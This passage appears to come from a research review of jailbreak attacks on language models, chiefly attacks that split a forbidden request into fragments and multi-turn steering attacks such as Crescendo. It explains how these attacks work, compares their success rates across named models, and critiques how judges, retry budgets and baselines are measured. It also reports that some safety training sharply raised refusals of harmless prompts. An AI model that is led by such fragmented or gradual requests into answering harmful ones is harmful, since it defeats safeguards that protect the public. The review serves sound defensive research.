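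GPT-4's drop from 58% to 4% is much too large to be chance, but it may not reflect better refusal, because a reply that misunderstands the request counts as safe in the scoring.

Both versions of the request in the experiment replaced the revealing words with a code, because uncoded attacks had hardly ever worked in early trials. The result is good evidence that the number of turns can change a model's response, but it doesn't measure how much splitting helps an attack written in ordinary English.

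A related test with images comes closer to that comparison. Broomfield and colleagues wrote the forbidden phrase as text in a single image, or split it across several images, with no code in either case. Splitting the phrase raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 25% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 13% to 37% on GPT-4o. The rate fell from 72% to 30% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and hardly changed on two of the other three models.

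So the same meaning doesn't reliably get the same response, but neither form is always more dangerous. That fits mismatched generalisation reasonably well, if each company's refusal examples happened to cover different forms. It would also fit the simpler explanation that some models read split text badly. The researchers used the same idea to build a guardrail that rewrites a request in plain English before checking it.

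### Attention to harmful words

Li and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for DrAttack, arguing that breaking up a request reduces the model's "attention" to combinations of harmful words. In a language model, attention is a set of weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it processes the next. Researchers can measure these weights, but Li and colleagues' evidence doesn't include them.

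Instead, they gave Llama 2 and Vicuna harmful requests, whole and in fragments, and measured the probability of a refusal by averaging the probabilities of its first five tokens. The fragments made these tokens much less likely. This confirms that fragmentation affects the very start of the reply, but it doesn't show why. The cause could be lower attention to harmful words, a failure to understand the fragments, or an unusual layout that seldom came before a refusal in training.

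Sun and colleagues made a more careful comparison in 2026, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. For each model they found a typical refusal opening and a typical accepting one, then calculated

$$D = \log p(\text{refusal opening}) - \log p(\text{accepting opening})$$

for the whole request and for a version with labels in place of the sensitive words. A higher $D$ means a stronger lean towards refusing. Suppose the sauce chatbot has a 60% chance of opening with a refusal and a 3% chance of opening with "Sure". $D$ is then $\ln(0.60/0.03)$, or about 3.0. If fragments change those chances to 10% and 40%, $D$ falls to about −1.4.

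$D$ was consistently lower for the fragmented versions. The labels' definitions were plainly visible, so difficulty decoding them is a less likely explanation here than it would be for a heavily disguised request.

The lower $D$ could have other explanations. The fragmented prompt that Sun and colleagues give as an example also tells the model to open with agreement. If all the fragmented prompts did this, the instruction would lower $D$ even if fragmentation had no effect. Testing the whole request with the same instruction would check for this, and Yang and colleagues ran a similar control for Jigsaw Puzzles. $D$ also depends on each model's most common refusal opening, so a model that refused fragmented requests in different words would have a lower $D$ without being any more willing to answer.

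Both experiments changed the prompt and recorded a change in the output. They can show that something about the fragmented prompt weakens refusal, but they can't identify what, because many things about the prompt changed at once. Neither experiment altered the process inside the model that is supposed to cause the effect.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

More direct evidence comes from experiments on models' internal activity. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied two signals in small open models, one linked to harmful content and the other to refusal. At any point in a text, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers, $h$. To find the harm signal, they averaged this list over 300 harmful prompts and over 300 harmless ones, and took the direction from one average to the other:

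$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

The signal is stronger the more closely a new prompt's internal state points along $v$. The researchers read the harm signal at the last token of the request and found the refusal signal in the same way at a point just after it. Earlier experiments had shown that removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, so the refusal signal is at least partly a cause of refusal.

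The two signals can come apart. The table shows what happened in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak.

| Attack | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (role play) | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR (rewording) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in computer code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

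With DAN, the model registered the request as harmful and complied anyway. With CodeAttack, the prompt looked much like a harmless one internally, and the harm signal appeared only once the model was writing the harmful answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that by then the model is already committed to complying. (PAIR is harder to explain, because the refusal signal was present from the start and the model still answered.)

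The researchers then trained the models so that the two signals would rise together, both before the reply and in its first 32 tokens. Across four attacks, the average success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen 2.5 7B. This is better evidence of a cause than the log-probability comparison, because they changed the model itself. It isn't conclusive, because the training also taught the models to write refusals to harmful prompts, which may account for some of the improvement.

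None of the three attacks in the table is ordinary fragmentation. CodeAttack is probably the closest, because the model has to work out the request from an unfamiliar form. If fragmentation works similarly, both signals should be weak when the reply begins and grow as the model puts the answer together. Testing this would require recording both signals for a whole request and for its fragments, then restoring whichever signal was missing and checking whether the model then refuses.

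Late recognition would also be a problem for detectors that read a model's internal state. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that reads this state before the reply starts. It worked on both the standard and reasoning versions of the small model Qwen3-8B, but it would miss a request whose harm becomes clear only after extended reasoning.

### Does better reasoning help?

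A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. Those steps might help it recognize that the fragments form a harmful request, or they might just make it better at reassembling the fragments.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested 15 models on 100 AdvBench requests. Each request appeared whole or in two, three or four pieces, always with the same neutral instruction at the end. A judge model counted a reply as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request. In short prompts, all the models responded safely to every whole request. The average rate of safe responses fell to 60% for requests in two pieces, 54% for three and 52% for four.

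Models had little trouble reassembling the pieces. GPT-OSS-20B reconstructed 95% to 100% of harmless tasks that the researchers had split up in the same way and scattered through 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. Its safe rate on harmful requests in the same conditions was only 40% to 53%. The harmless tasks are an imperfect stand-in for the harmful ones, but poor comprehension is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

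The next table gives safe rates for some of the models, with the three ways of splitting averaged together. "Long" means 64,000 tokens.

| Model | Fragments, short | Fragments, long | Whole request, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 16% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 61% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 71% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 52% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 15% | 96% |
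| GPT-OSS-20B | 89% | 48% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 40% | 98% |

OpenAI's newer models did much better than GPT-4.1, but ability alone can't explain these results. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B, and in long prompts both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B did better than the larger models in their families. Differences in safety training probably matter more, though the companies don't publish enough detail to check.

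Varying the reasoning effort within one model is a cleaner test because the training stays the same. On GPT-OSS-120B, going from low to high effort raised the safe rate for fragmented requests from 72% to 92% in short prompts and from 12% to 63% in long ones. More reasoning helped this model refuse, but at high effort it still fully answered more than a third of the fragmented requests in long prompts.

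The researchers also sorted GPT-OSS-20B's failures by reading its written reasoning, this time with 16,000 tokens of surrounding text.

| Effort | Safe | Combined the pieces but missed the harm | Gave a warning but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, the model usually reassembled the request without recognizing that it was harmful. Extra reasoning removed most of those failures, but only halved the cases where the model noticed a problem and answered anyway. Those cases resemble the DAN result, in which the harm signal was present but the refusal signal was not. The written reasoning may not accurately reflect what produced each answer, so the table doesn't prove that better recognition caused the improvement.

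Making a model do more work can also help the attacker. When Sun and colleagues had models write out the rebuilt request before answering, their attack's success rate rose from 82% to 97% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 90% to 99% on GPT-4o mini. In the other experiment, more reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B safer. Timing may explain the difference, since higher reasoning effort adds thought before the reply begins, while Sun and colleagues had the model decode the request inside a reply that it had already been told to open with agreement.

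Developers can also train reasoning models specifically for safety. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* compared two such methods, SafePATH and STAR-1, on a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both raised the safe rate for whole requests from 72% to 100%. For fragments, SafePATH raised it from 34% to 82% and STAR-1 raised it to 55%. Both also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts, 41.2% with SafePATH and 36.4% with STAR-1, up from 1.6%.

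## How success is measured and attacks are compared

Most evidence about splitting attacks consists of attack success rates. These depend on the attack and the model, but also on how many tries the attacker gets, who judges the replies and which requests the researchers use. Changing only the number of tries or the judge can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

### What each baseline controls for

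A baseline is a simpler or older method that researchers run alongside an attack for comparison. These are the usual ones.

| Baseline | What the attacker does | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request, once | Asks the forbidden question in plain words | Whether the model would have refused at all |
| Direct request, repeated | Asks the same question many times | Whether extra tries explain the success |
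| PAP | Rewrites the request to be more persuasive | Whether new wording is enough |
| PAIR | Keeps rewriting it, using the model's replies | Whether a general search does as well |
| GCG | Adds a suffix found with a model's weights | How much access to weights helps |
| Crescendo | Steers a conversation towards the subject | Whether a conversation works without fragments |

Testing the direct request matters because some test questions aren't harmful, and a jailbreak can't get around a refusal the model would never have given. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the prompts had worked when asked directly. One of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

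Repeating the direct request controls for luck. A model's replies are partly random, so it may answer a request it refused earlier. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with a setting that made its replies unusually random, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison scored 88% on that model with about as many tries, though with a different judge. Most of the others scored below 60%, so they may have been worse than repeating the direct request.

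A paper that reports beating a baseline such as PAIR may have tested a much smaller version of it than its designers used. PAIR's designers ran 30 parallel searches of three rounds each. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) mainly used three searches of five rounds, because the original version was too expensive to run on commercial models. PAIR did better with a larger budget, but the full version used roughly 256,000 to 282,000 tokens per attack, compared with about 9,000 for the paper's own method.

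Crescendo has several successors. Chain of Attack plans a series of questions and checks whether the replies are getting closer to the forbidden subject. Foot-in-the-Door makes each request go slightly further than the last. ActorBreaker, also called ActorAttack, approaches the subject through people or things connected with it. X-Teaming uses several models to plan and revise the conversation.

None of these baselines isolates the effect of splitting a question. Isolating it requires a control like the one in the Jigsaw Puzzles paper, which kept the attack's instructions but left the question whole.

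### Attempts and questions

Suppose researchers try each of $n$ questions $K$ times, and let $s_{ik}$ be 1 if attempt $k$ on question $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. They can then report either of two success rates:

$$\text{per attempt} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{ik} \qquad\qquad \text{per question} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k}\, s_{ik}$$

The headline success rate for Jigsaw Puzzles, 93.76%, is per question, with five attempts at each. The average rate per attempt was 77.3%. Someone who can retry freely will care more about the per-question rate, while someone who risks losing an account after a few suspicious messages will care more about the per-attempt rate.

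If every attempt has the same chance of success $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

On GPT-4o, Jigsaw Puzzles succeeded on 66.81% of attempts. The formula gives $1-(1-0.6681)^5$, or 99.6%, which would leave less than one of the 189 questions unanswered. The measured rate was 89.42%, which leaves about 20 unanswered. The attack must therefore have failed repeatedly on some questions, as it did on Gemini. Both measured rates would fit if, for example, GPT-4o never answered about a tenth of the questions and answered the rest on three attempts out of four.

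When questions differ in difficulty, the formula overestimates the rate per question. A reader therefore can't work out one rate from the other, and papers need to report both.

Yang and colleagues also tried each direct request five times. On Llama 3.1 70B, 12.59% of these tries succeeded, and they got answers to 27.16% of the questions, while Jigsaw Puzzles got answers to 99.12%. Repeated tries therefore explain only a small part of the attack's success on that model, and even less on the other four, where five direct tries got answers to at most 5% of the questions.

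An attack with a low success rate per attempt can become likely to succeed when it is repeated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which counts every attempt separately, PAIR succeeded 7.66% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8. If all the requests had been equally hard, nine attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. They probably weren't, so the real chance would be lower.

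Some papers compare one method's success rate over many tries with another's on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG on a Llama 2 model. The study generated 392 replies to each request with its own method and used the best one, but generated only one reply per request with GCG. With 392 tries, a method that works 1% of the time on each try would succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

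Changing the number of attempts can also change which attack scores higher. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, and a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. On the open model Vicuna, DeepInception scored 32% with one reply per request, while rewriting scored 64% with up to 25 replies. With up to five replies each, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The researchers had also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

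### What the judge counts

The simplest judge, a keyword test, checks for standard refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this test with stricter judges, using eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The keyword test counted it as successful 96.0% of the time, more than any other attack, but a model judge using the StrongREJECT scoring rules from Souly and colleagues counted it as successful 2.7% of the time. The translated requests had often confused the models. Of 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers read, 31 just translated the request back into English.

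StrongREJECT gives a reply the score

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ rate how specific and convincing the reply is, from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes. If the sauce shop's chatbot told a customer that the sauce contains "vinegar and spices", a judge might give it 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. The score would be exactly 0.5, which is not quite enough. A full recipe with quantities might get 5 and 4, for a score of 0.875. The keyword test would count both replies.

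The choice of judge matters for fragmentation attacks because a model that puts the pieces together wrongly often gives an irrelevant answer instead of a refusal. *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Jigsaw Puzzles on GPT-OSS-20B with 159 HarmBench requests and three judges. The attack succeeded 25.8% of the time by the keyword test, 13.2% by HarmBench's classifier, and 0% by GPT-4o mini's judgments.

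In the same test, ActorAttack's success rate was 91.7% when scored by keywords, 14.1% with HarmBench's classifier and 3.2% with GPT-4o mini. Its conversations tended to drift away from the original request. One meant to produce a guide to identity theft ended with a question about how a famous fraudster had influenced modern security.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison if it makes different mistakes on different models. Let $a$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

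$$ta + f(1-a)$$

Suppose attacks on two chatbots each succeed in half of all attempts. On the first chatbot, the judge correctly identifies 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the second chatbot appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues use an example with the same results to argue that researchers should report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack. Yang and colleagues reported accuracy by model for Jigsaw Puzzles and found that their judge was least reliable on GPT-4o mini.

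Extra attempts make false positives more likely, because one mistake by the judge is enough to record a success. If the judge wrongly counts 5% of failed replies as successes, an attack that fails 15 times in a row still has a 54% chance of being recorded as a success. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 answer 50 direct requests 100 times each. The keyword test counted every request as successful at least once. The judge that followed StrongREJECT counted 50% of the requests as successful, and one of the researchers, who checked the replies informally, counted about 42%.

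### Jigsaw Puzzles against PAIR and PAP

Yang and colleagues compared Jigsaw Puzzles with PAIR and PAP on GPT-4, using 50 questions from AdvBench. They allowed 15 attempts per question and counted a question as a success if any attempt worked. A GPT-4 judge scored replies from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning harmful. They left out GCG because only PAP and PAIR had worked on GPT-4 in the study whose settings they followed.

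| Attack | No defence | Instruction to resist persuasion | Instruction about split questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Puzzles | 92% | 84% | 76% |
| PAP | 88% | 38% | Not tested |
| PAIR | 54% | 14% | Not tested |

The four-point lead over PAP is a difference of two questions and could easily be due to chance. The 19-question lead over PAIR is much more convincing. However, the methods don't do the same amount of work per attempt. Jigsaw Puzzles sends one short series of messages, while PAIR may write and test many prompts.

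Counting a question as a success if any of 15 attempts works also hides large differences between methods. If all the questions were equally hard, an attack that worked on 16% of attempts would score about 92%. An attack that consistently failed on four questions but worked nearly every time on the rest might get the same score. Jigsaw Puzzles succeeded on 94% of its attempts on GPT-4 in the main experiment, which used other questions and another judge. It may therefore be considerably more reliable than PAP, but the published comparison doesn't give the success rates per attempt needed to confirm this.

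The last two columns show tests with a sentence added to GPT-4's system prompt. The first sentence was designed against PAP, so it isn't surprising that it affected Jigsaw Puzzles less. It is fairer to compare the attacks when each faces the sentence aimed at it, and Jigsaw Puzzles still had the higher success rate then, at 76% compared with 38% for PAP.

### Equal budgets and three judges

The most careful comparison of multi-turn attacks is MT-JailBench, published in May 2026. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Crescendo and the four successors described above in one framework and ran them on 159 HarmBench requests. The same open model, Qwen2.5-32B, wrote the attacker's messages for all five.

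The comparison used two budgets, both with conversations of up to five turns. The larger one followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model, including retries and restarts. The smaller one allowed ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

They also used three judges, with instructions adapted from the attacks' own papers. A strict result required all three to agree. The table shows how much the budget and the judges affected the results on GPT-4o.

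| Attack | Larger budget, own judge | Smaller budget, own judge | Larger budget, all judges | Smaller budget, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo ranks fourth in the first column and first in the last. ActorBreaker depended heavily on its budget, probably because it normally starts again with a different "actor" when a conversation fails. Foot-in-the-Door barely needed the extra budget, but most of its successes no longer counted when all three judges had to agree. With the smaller budget, Chain of Attack's judge counted less than half as many Foot-in-the-Door successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did.

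The next table shows the results on all four models with the smaller budget and all three judges.

| Target model | Crescendo | X-Teaming | Chain of Attack | Foot-in-the-Door | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 59.8% | 44.7% | 17.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.5% | 59.1% | 40.3% | 28.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 25.2% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 10.7% |

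Crescendo, the oldest of the five attacks, led on three of the four models, and X-Teaming led on GPT-5. Any one of the gaps between the two could be chance, because with 159 requests, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of nearly eight points either way. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o even rose by five points with a smaller budget. On GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the gap between these two attacks and the other three is much less likely to be chance. On the other two models, Chain of Attack came within about seven points of second place.

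All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may share some mistakes, and GPT-4o was also one of the target models. Requiring the judges to agree may also penalise attacks that use a lenient judge. Such an attack stops as soon as its own judge counts a response as a success, even if another turn or two might have produced one that the other judges would also count.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped components between the attacks to find out which components mattered. How an attack wrote its messages made the most difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks, write each message in response to the model's last reply, while the other three plan the conversation in advance. An attack that combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's methods for revising and retrying beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. On the other two, Claude Sonnet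 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Crescendo alone did better.

Another test repeated Crescendo up to 15 times with the same basic strategy and compared this with working through a list of X-Teaming's prepared strategies. The success rates were about the same. Part of the apparent benefit of varied strategies may therefore come from making more attempts.

### Where fragmentation ranks

MT-JailBench covers gradual steering and related methods. It did not test Jigsaw Puzzles or any other fragmentation attack, so it can't rank them.

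Feng and colleagues partly fill this gap. They ran Jigsaw Puzzles and six other multi-turn attacks on the same requests, with the same judges and one finished conversation per request. The table shows their results on HarmBench, scored by the benchmark's own classifier.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Puzzles | 17.6% | 32.7% | 62.3% | 13.2% |
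| Crescendo | 40.9% | 34.0% | 47.8% | 35.2% |
| X-Teaming | 45.3% | 22.0% | 44.7% | 18.9% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 28.3% | 23.9% | 18.2% | 6.9% |
| GOAT | 22.6% | 4.4% | 29.6% | 3.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 17.6% | 12.0% | 19.5% | 5.7% |
| ActorAttack | 7.7% | 9.6% | 11.5% | 14.1% |

GOAT uses known single-turn tricks over several turns. Jigsaw Puzzles did best on GPT-4.1 mini, where it also led these attacks on the 520 AdvBench requests, with 58.7% to Crescendo's 48.5%. It was about level with Crescendo on Llama 3.1 8B and well behind on the other two models. Qwen2.5-3B is very small and may have had trouble joining the pieces. The researchers' own attack, a small model trained to write whole conversations in advance, beat all seven on every model in the table.

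The attacks did not have equal budgets. The six attacks other than Jigsaw Puzzles developed their conversations against GPT-4.1 mini (GPT-4o for X-Teaming), and the researchers then sent the finished messages to each target. This should have helped most of them on GPT-4.1 mini, though Jigsaw Puzzles still won there. Reusing the messages probably put them at a disadvantage on the other models. Jigsaw Puzzles asks for a long answer, so short reply limits may have hurt it. The two smallest models could write only 300 tokens per turn.

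There is also a more general reason to be cautious about this ranking. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the same attacks on two of the same models, also using the 159 standard HarmBench requests, the same classifier and one attempt per request.

| Model and attack | Feng and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Crescendo | 35.2% | 10.7% |
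| GPT-OSS-20B, ActorAttack | 14.1% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Crescendo | 34.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ActorAttack | 9.6% | 29.6% |

On both models, the two papers rank the attacks differently. This must come from how each team rebuilt and ran the attacks. The differences between the two papers' results are as large as many of the differences between methods within either paper, so a single team's ranking could easily reflect how well it implemented each attack.

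Results don't always vary this much. *AJAR* (2026) ran Crescendo on the same 200 requests in two software frameworks, with the same limit on turns. The attack succeeded 91.0% of the time in the paper's own framework and 87.5% in the other. The paper attributes the higher rate to how its framework keeps track of the conversation. But 22 requests succeeded only in that framework and 15 only in the other, a difference that could well be chance.

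Whether fragmentation or steering works better therefore seems to depend on the model. There appears to be no comparison yet that includes a fragmentation attack, gives every method the same budget and covers current frontier models.

### What a fair comparison must report

A fair comparison needs a clear definition of success and evidence that the judge applies it correctly. Researchers can get that evidence by checking a sample of replies by hand for each attack and each model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the final judge separate from any judge that guides the attack, because an attack can learn to satisfy the judge it trains or searches against. For fragmentation attacks, it would help to report wrongly assembled questions separately from refusals. Both count as failed attacks, but a better model might assemble the questions correctly without any change in its safety training.

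A paper should report success rates per attempt and per question, preferably with a curve showing how the per-question rate rises with more tries. The attack budget should include the target model's replies, retries and restarts, as well as tokens and calls to helper models, because two attacks that each use ten replies can require very different amounts of computation. Direct requests should get the same number of tries and the same settings as the attack.

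Many attacks come in several versions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting the success rate of each version, the best and average rates, and the share of requests on which at least one version worked. This would keep researchers from picking the best version after the fact and presenting it as typical. It would also show whether the versions succeed on different requests, in which case someone who tried them all would succeed on more requests than with the best version alone.

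Readers also need the exact model version, its settings and the limit on reply length, since results may not carry over from one release to the next. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, persuasion alone succeeded on 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Repeating the experiment would show how much of a gap between attacks is due to chance.

For a fragmentation attack, the most informative extra test is a control that asks the same question unsplit. Splitting harmless questions in the same way would show how often the model can reassemble the pieces. For a decomposition attack, researchers should report uplift, which is how much the model's answers help an attacker beyond what the attacker could do without them.

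## Whether using several turns makes the difference

Sending an attack over several turns instead of in one message changes three things at once. It splits the attacker's text across messages, adds the model's replies to the conversation history, and lets the attacker read each reply before writing the next message, so they can try again whenever the model refuses.

Suppose the sauce shop's customer fails with one long message but gets the recipe after five short ones. The chatbot may have missed a request that was spread out, or its earlier friendly answers may have made a refusal less likely. Or the customer may just have had five chances instead of one, in which case five unrelated messages in five new chats might have worked as well.

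### Jigsaw Puzzles with and without turns

An attacker using Jigsaw Puzzles prepares every message in advance, so the attack can be used to test whether several turns help even when the attacker doesn't adapt to the replies. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of the attack. The first put the rules and all the fragments into one message. The second was also a single message, but it was formatted as a conversation, with typical replies from real runs inserted between the fragments. The third was the usual attack over real turns. All rates are per attempt.

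| Model | One message | Simulated conversation | Real turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.06% | 44.52% | 52.70% |
| GPT-4o | 10.86% | 17.57% | 66.81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.48% | 89.10% | 86.63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.87% | 86.88% | 86.88% |
| GPT-4 | 90.48% | 91.96% | 93.65% |

On GPT-4o, the simulated conversation added seven points and real turns added another 49. On GPT-4o mini, the simulated conversation added about 50 points and real turns added none. On Gemini, each step added eight or nine points.

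Splitting the question roughly tripled the attack's success rate on Llama, but it worked just as well when all the pieces were sent in a single turn, so the increase came from the splitting rather than from using several turns. The number of turns also made little difference on GPT-4, which is unsurprising because GPT-4 usually answered even when the question was whole.

Yang and colleagues think the single-message version did worse because sending all the fragments at once tends to trigger a model's safeguards. This explanation fits the results for GPT-4o but not for Llama. It also leaves open whether GPT-4o's refusal training or a separate filter was responsible.

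The wording of the replies probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's 49-point gain from real turns. The simulated conversation already contained cooperative replies, whereas in the real one GPT-4o sometimes refused before the end. The simulation lacked the structure of a real chat, in which the software marks each message as coming from the user or the model.

A cleaner test would insert the same typical replies as the model's turns in a real chat history. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test when they replaced GPT-4o's early refusals with a neutral reply. The attack then succeeded more often, so it evidently can work even when the model didn't write the reply itself.

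GPT-4o may be unusual in depending so much on real turns. In Broomfield and colleagues' matched test, the average difference was only three points, though it varied widely between models.

### Turning conversations into single prompts

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 537 successful jailbreak conversations that professional testers had written by hand and combined the user's messages from each into a single prompt. They call this method M2S, for "multi-turn to single-turn". It removes the model's replies and the attacker's chance to adapt to them.

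They tried three ways of formatting the prompt and compared each with a replay of the original conversation. A GPT-4o judge scored the replies using StrongREJECT.

| Model | Conversation | Single prompt, range of three formats | Best of the three for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
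| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's headline claim, that single prompts beat the conversations by up to 17.5 points, comes from the last column, where the single prompt gets three chances and the conversation gets one. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that they often report the best case and that an attacker may not know which format to choose.

With one try each, the difference ranged from 7.8 points in favour of the conversation to 14.3 points in favour of the single prompt. On average across all twelve combinations of model and format, the single prompt did only about two points better.

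The standard for success was fairly low. A reply counted if it scored at least 0.25, which it could reach with a rating of two out of five for both specificity and convincingness. When only perfect scores counted, the conversation did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of the conversations got a perfect score, compared with 15.6% to 22.9% of the single prompts. The reply to a single prompt has to cover everything the conversation covered in several replies, so it may contain less detail.

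The guardrail results also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Llama Guard 3 classified 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts in any one format. The single prompts had a higher rate than the conversations, at 71.0%, only when the researchers counted a success in any of the three formats.

The effect of converting a conversation into a single prompt varied by tactic. Burying a request among irrelevant instructions tended to work better in a single prompt. Telling the model to carry on from its own refusal seemed to need a real conversation, since a single prompt contains no earlier refusal.

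Once someone has found a series of messages that works, sending it over several turns often adds little. But the testers could read the model's replies while writing these conversations, and what they learned carried over into the single prompts. The replayed conversations couldn't adapt to the new models either, so the experiment compares two fixed scripts and can't measure the value of adapting.

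### Counting the tries

The largest reported advantages for multi-turn attacks tend to come from studies that let the attacker adapt. In *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025), an attacker model rewrote a forbidden request and sent it to the target. After each failure, it read the target's reply and wrote a follow-up in the same conversation, until it succeeded or reached a set number of turns. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five.

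The longer version had up to five chances to succeed. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, slightly more than the 86% that Reddy and colleagues measured. The conversation may still have helped, because some requests were surely harder than others, which would lower the 88%. But the comparison can't show how much it helped, because it has no control in which the attacker makes five attempts in five new chats. The result is therefore weak evidence for Reddy and colleagues' suggestion that long conversations wear down a model's defences.

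*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues more generally that researchers who count a success at any of $N$ turns should compare the result with a single-turn attack that gets $N$ attempts. It recommends judging only the last reply instead, so that every attack gets one chance.

Scoring only the final reply makes for a fairer comparison of methods, but it can miss real successes. A user who gets harmful instructions on the third message still has them if the chatbot refuses on the fifth. Stopping at the first apparent success can count failures as successes, because the judge may be wrong. When researchers reran X-Teaming's judge on replies that had ended an attack, only 92% still met its standard for stopping.

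Another solution is to give single-turn and multi-turn attacks the same number of calls to the target. He and colleagues limited multi-turn attacks to five turns and PAIR to five queries, with PAIR's earlier attempts hidden from the target. This comparison is especially useful because PAIR adapts to the target's replies without building a conversation, whereas Jigsaw Puzzles uses a conversation whose messages don't depend on the replies. A multi-turn attack that beats PAIR on equal terms must either benefit from the conversation history or write better messages.

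Zhang and colleagues found that retries and restarts can also matter a lot, so the number of turns is only part of the attack budget.

### Equal tries in the test, unequal searches before it

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared multi-turn with single-turn attacks, giving each side one try. Its benchmark contains 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. Another program wrote the single-turn attacks for the same goals. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap widened with the number of turns. In one category of harm, six-turn attacks had a success rate as much as 44.8 percentage points higher than single-turn ones.

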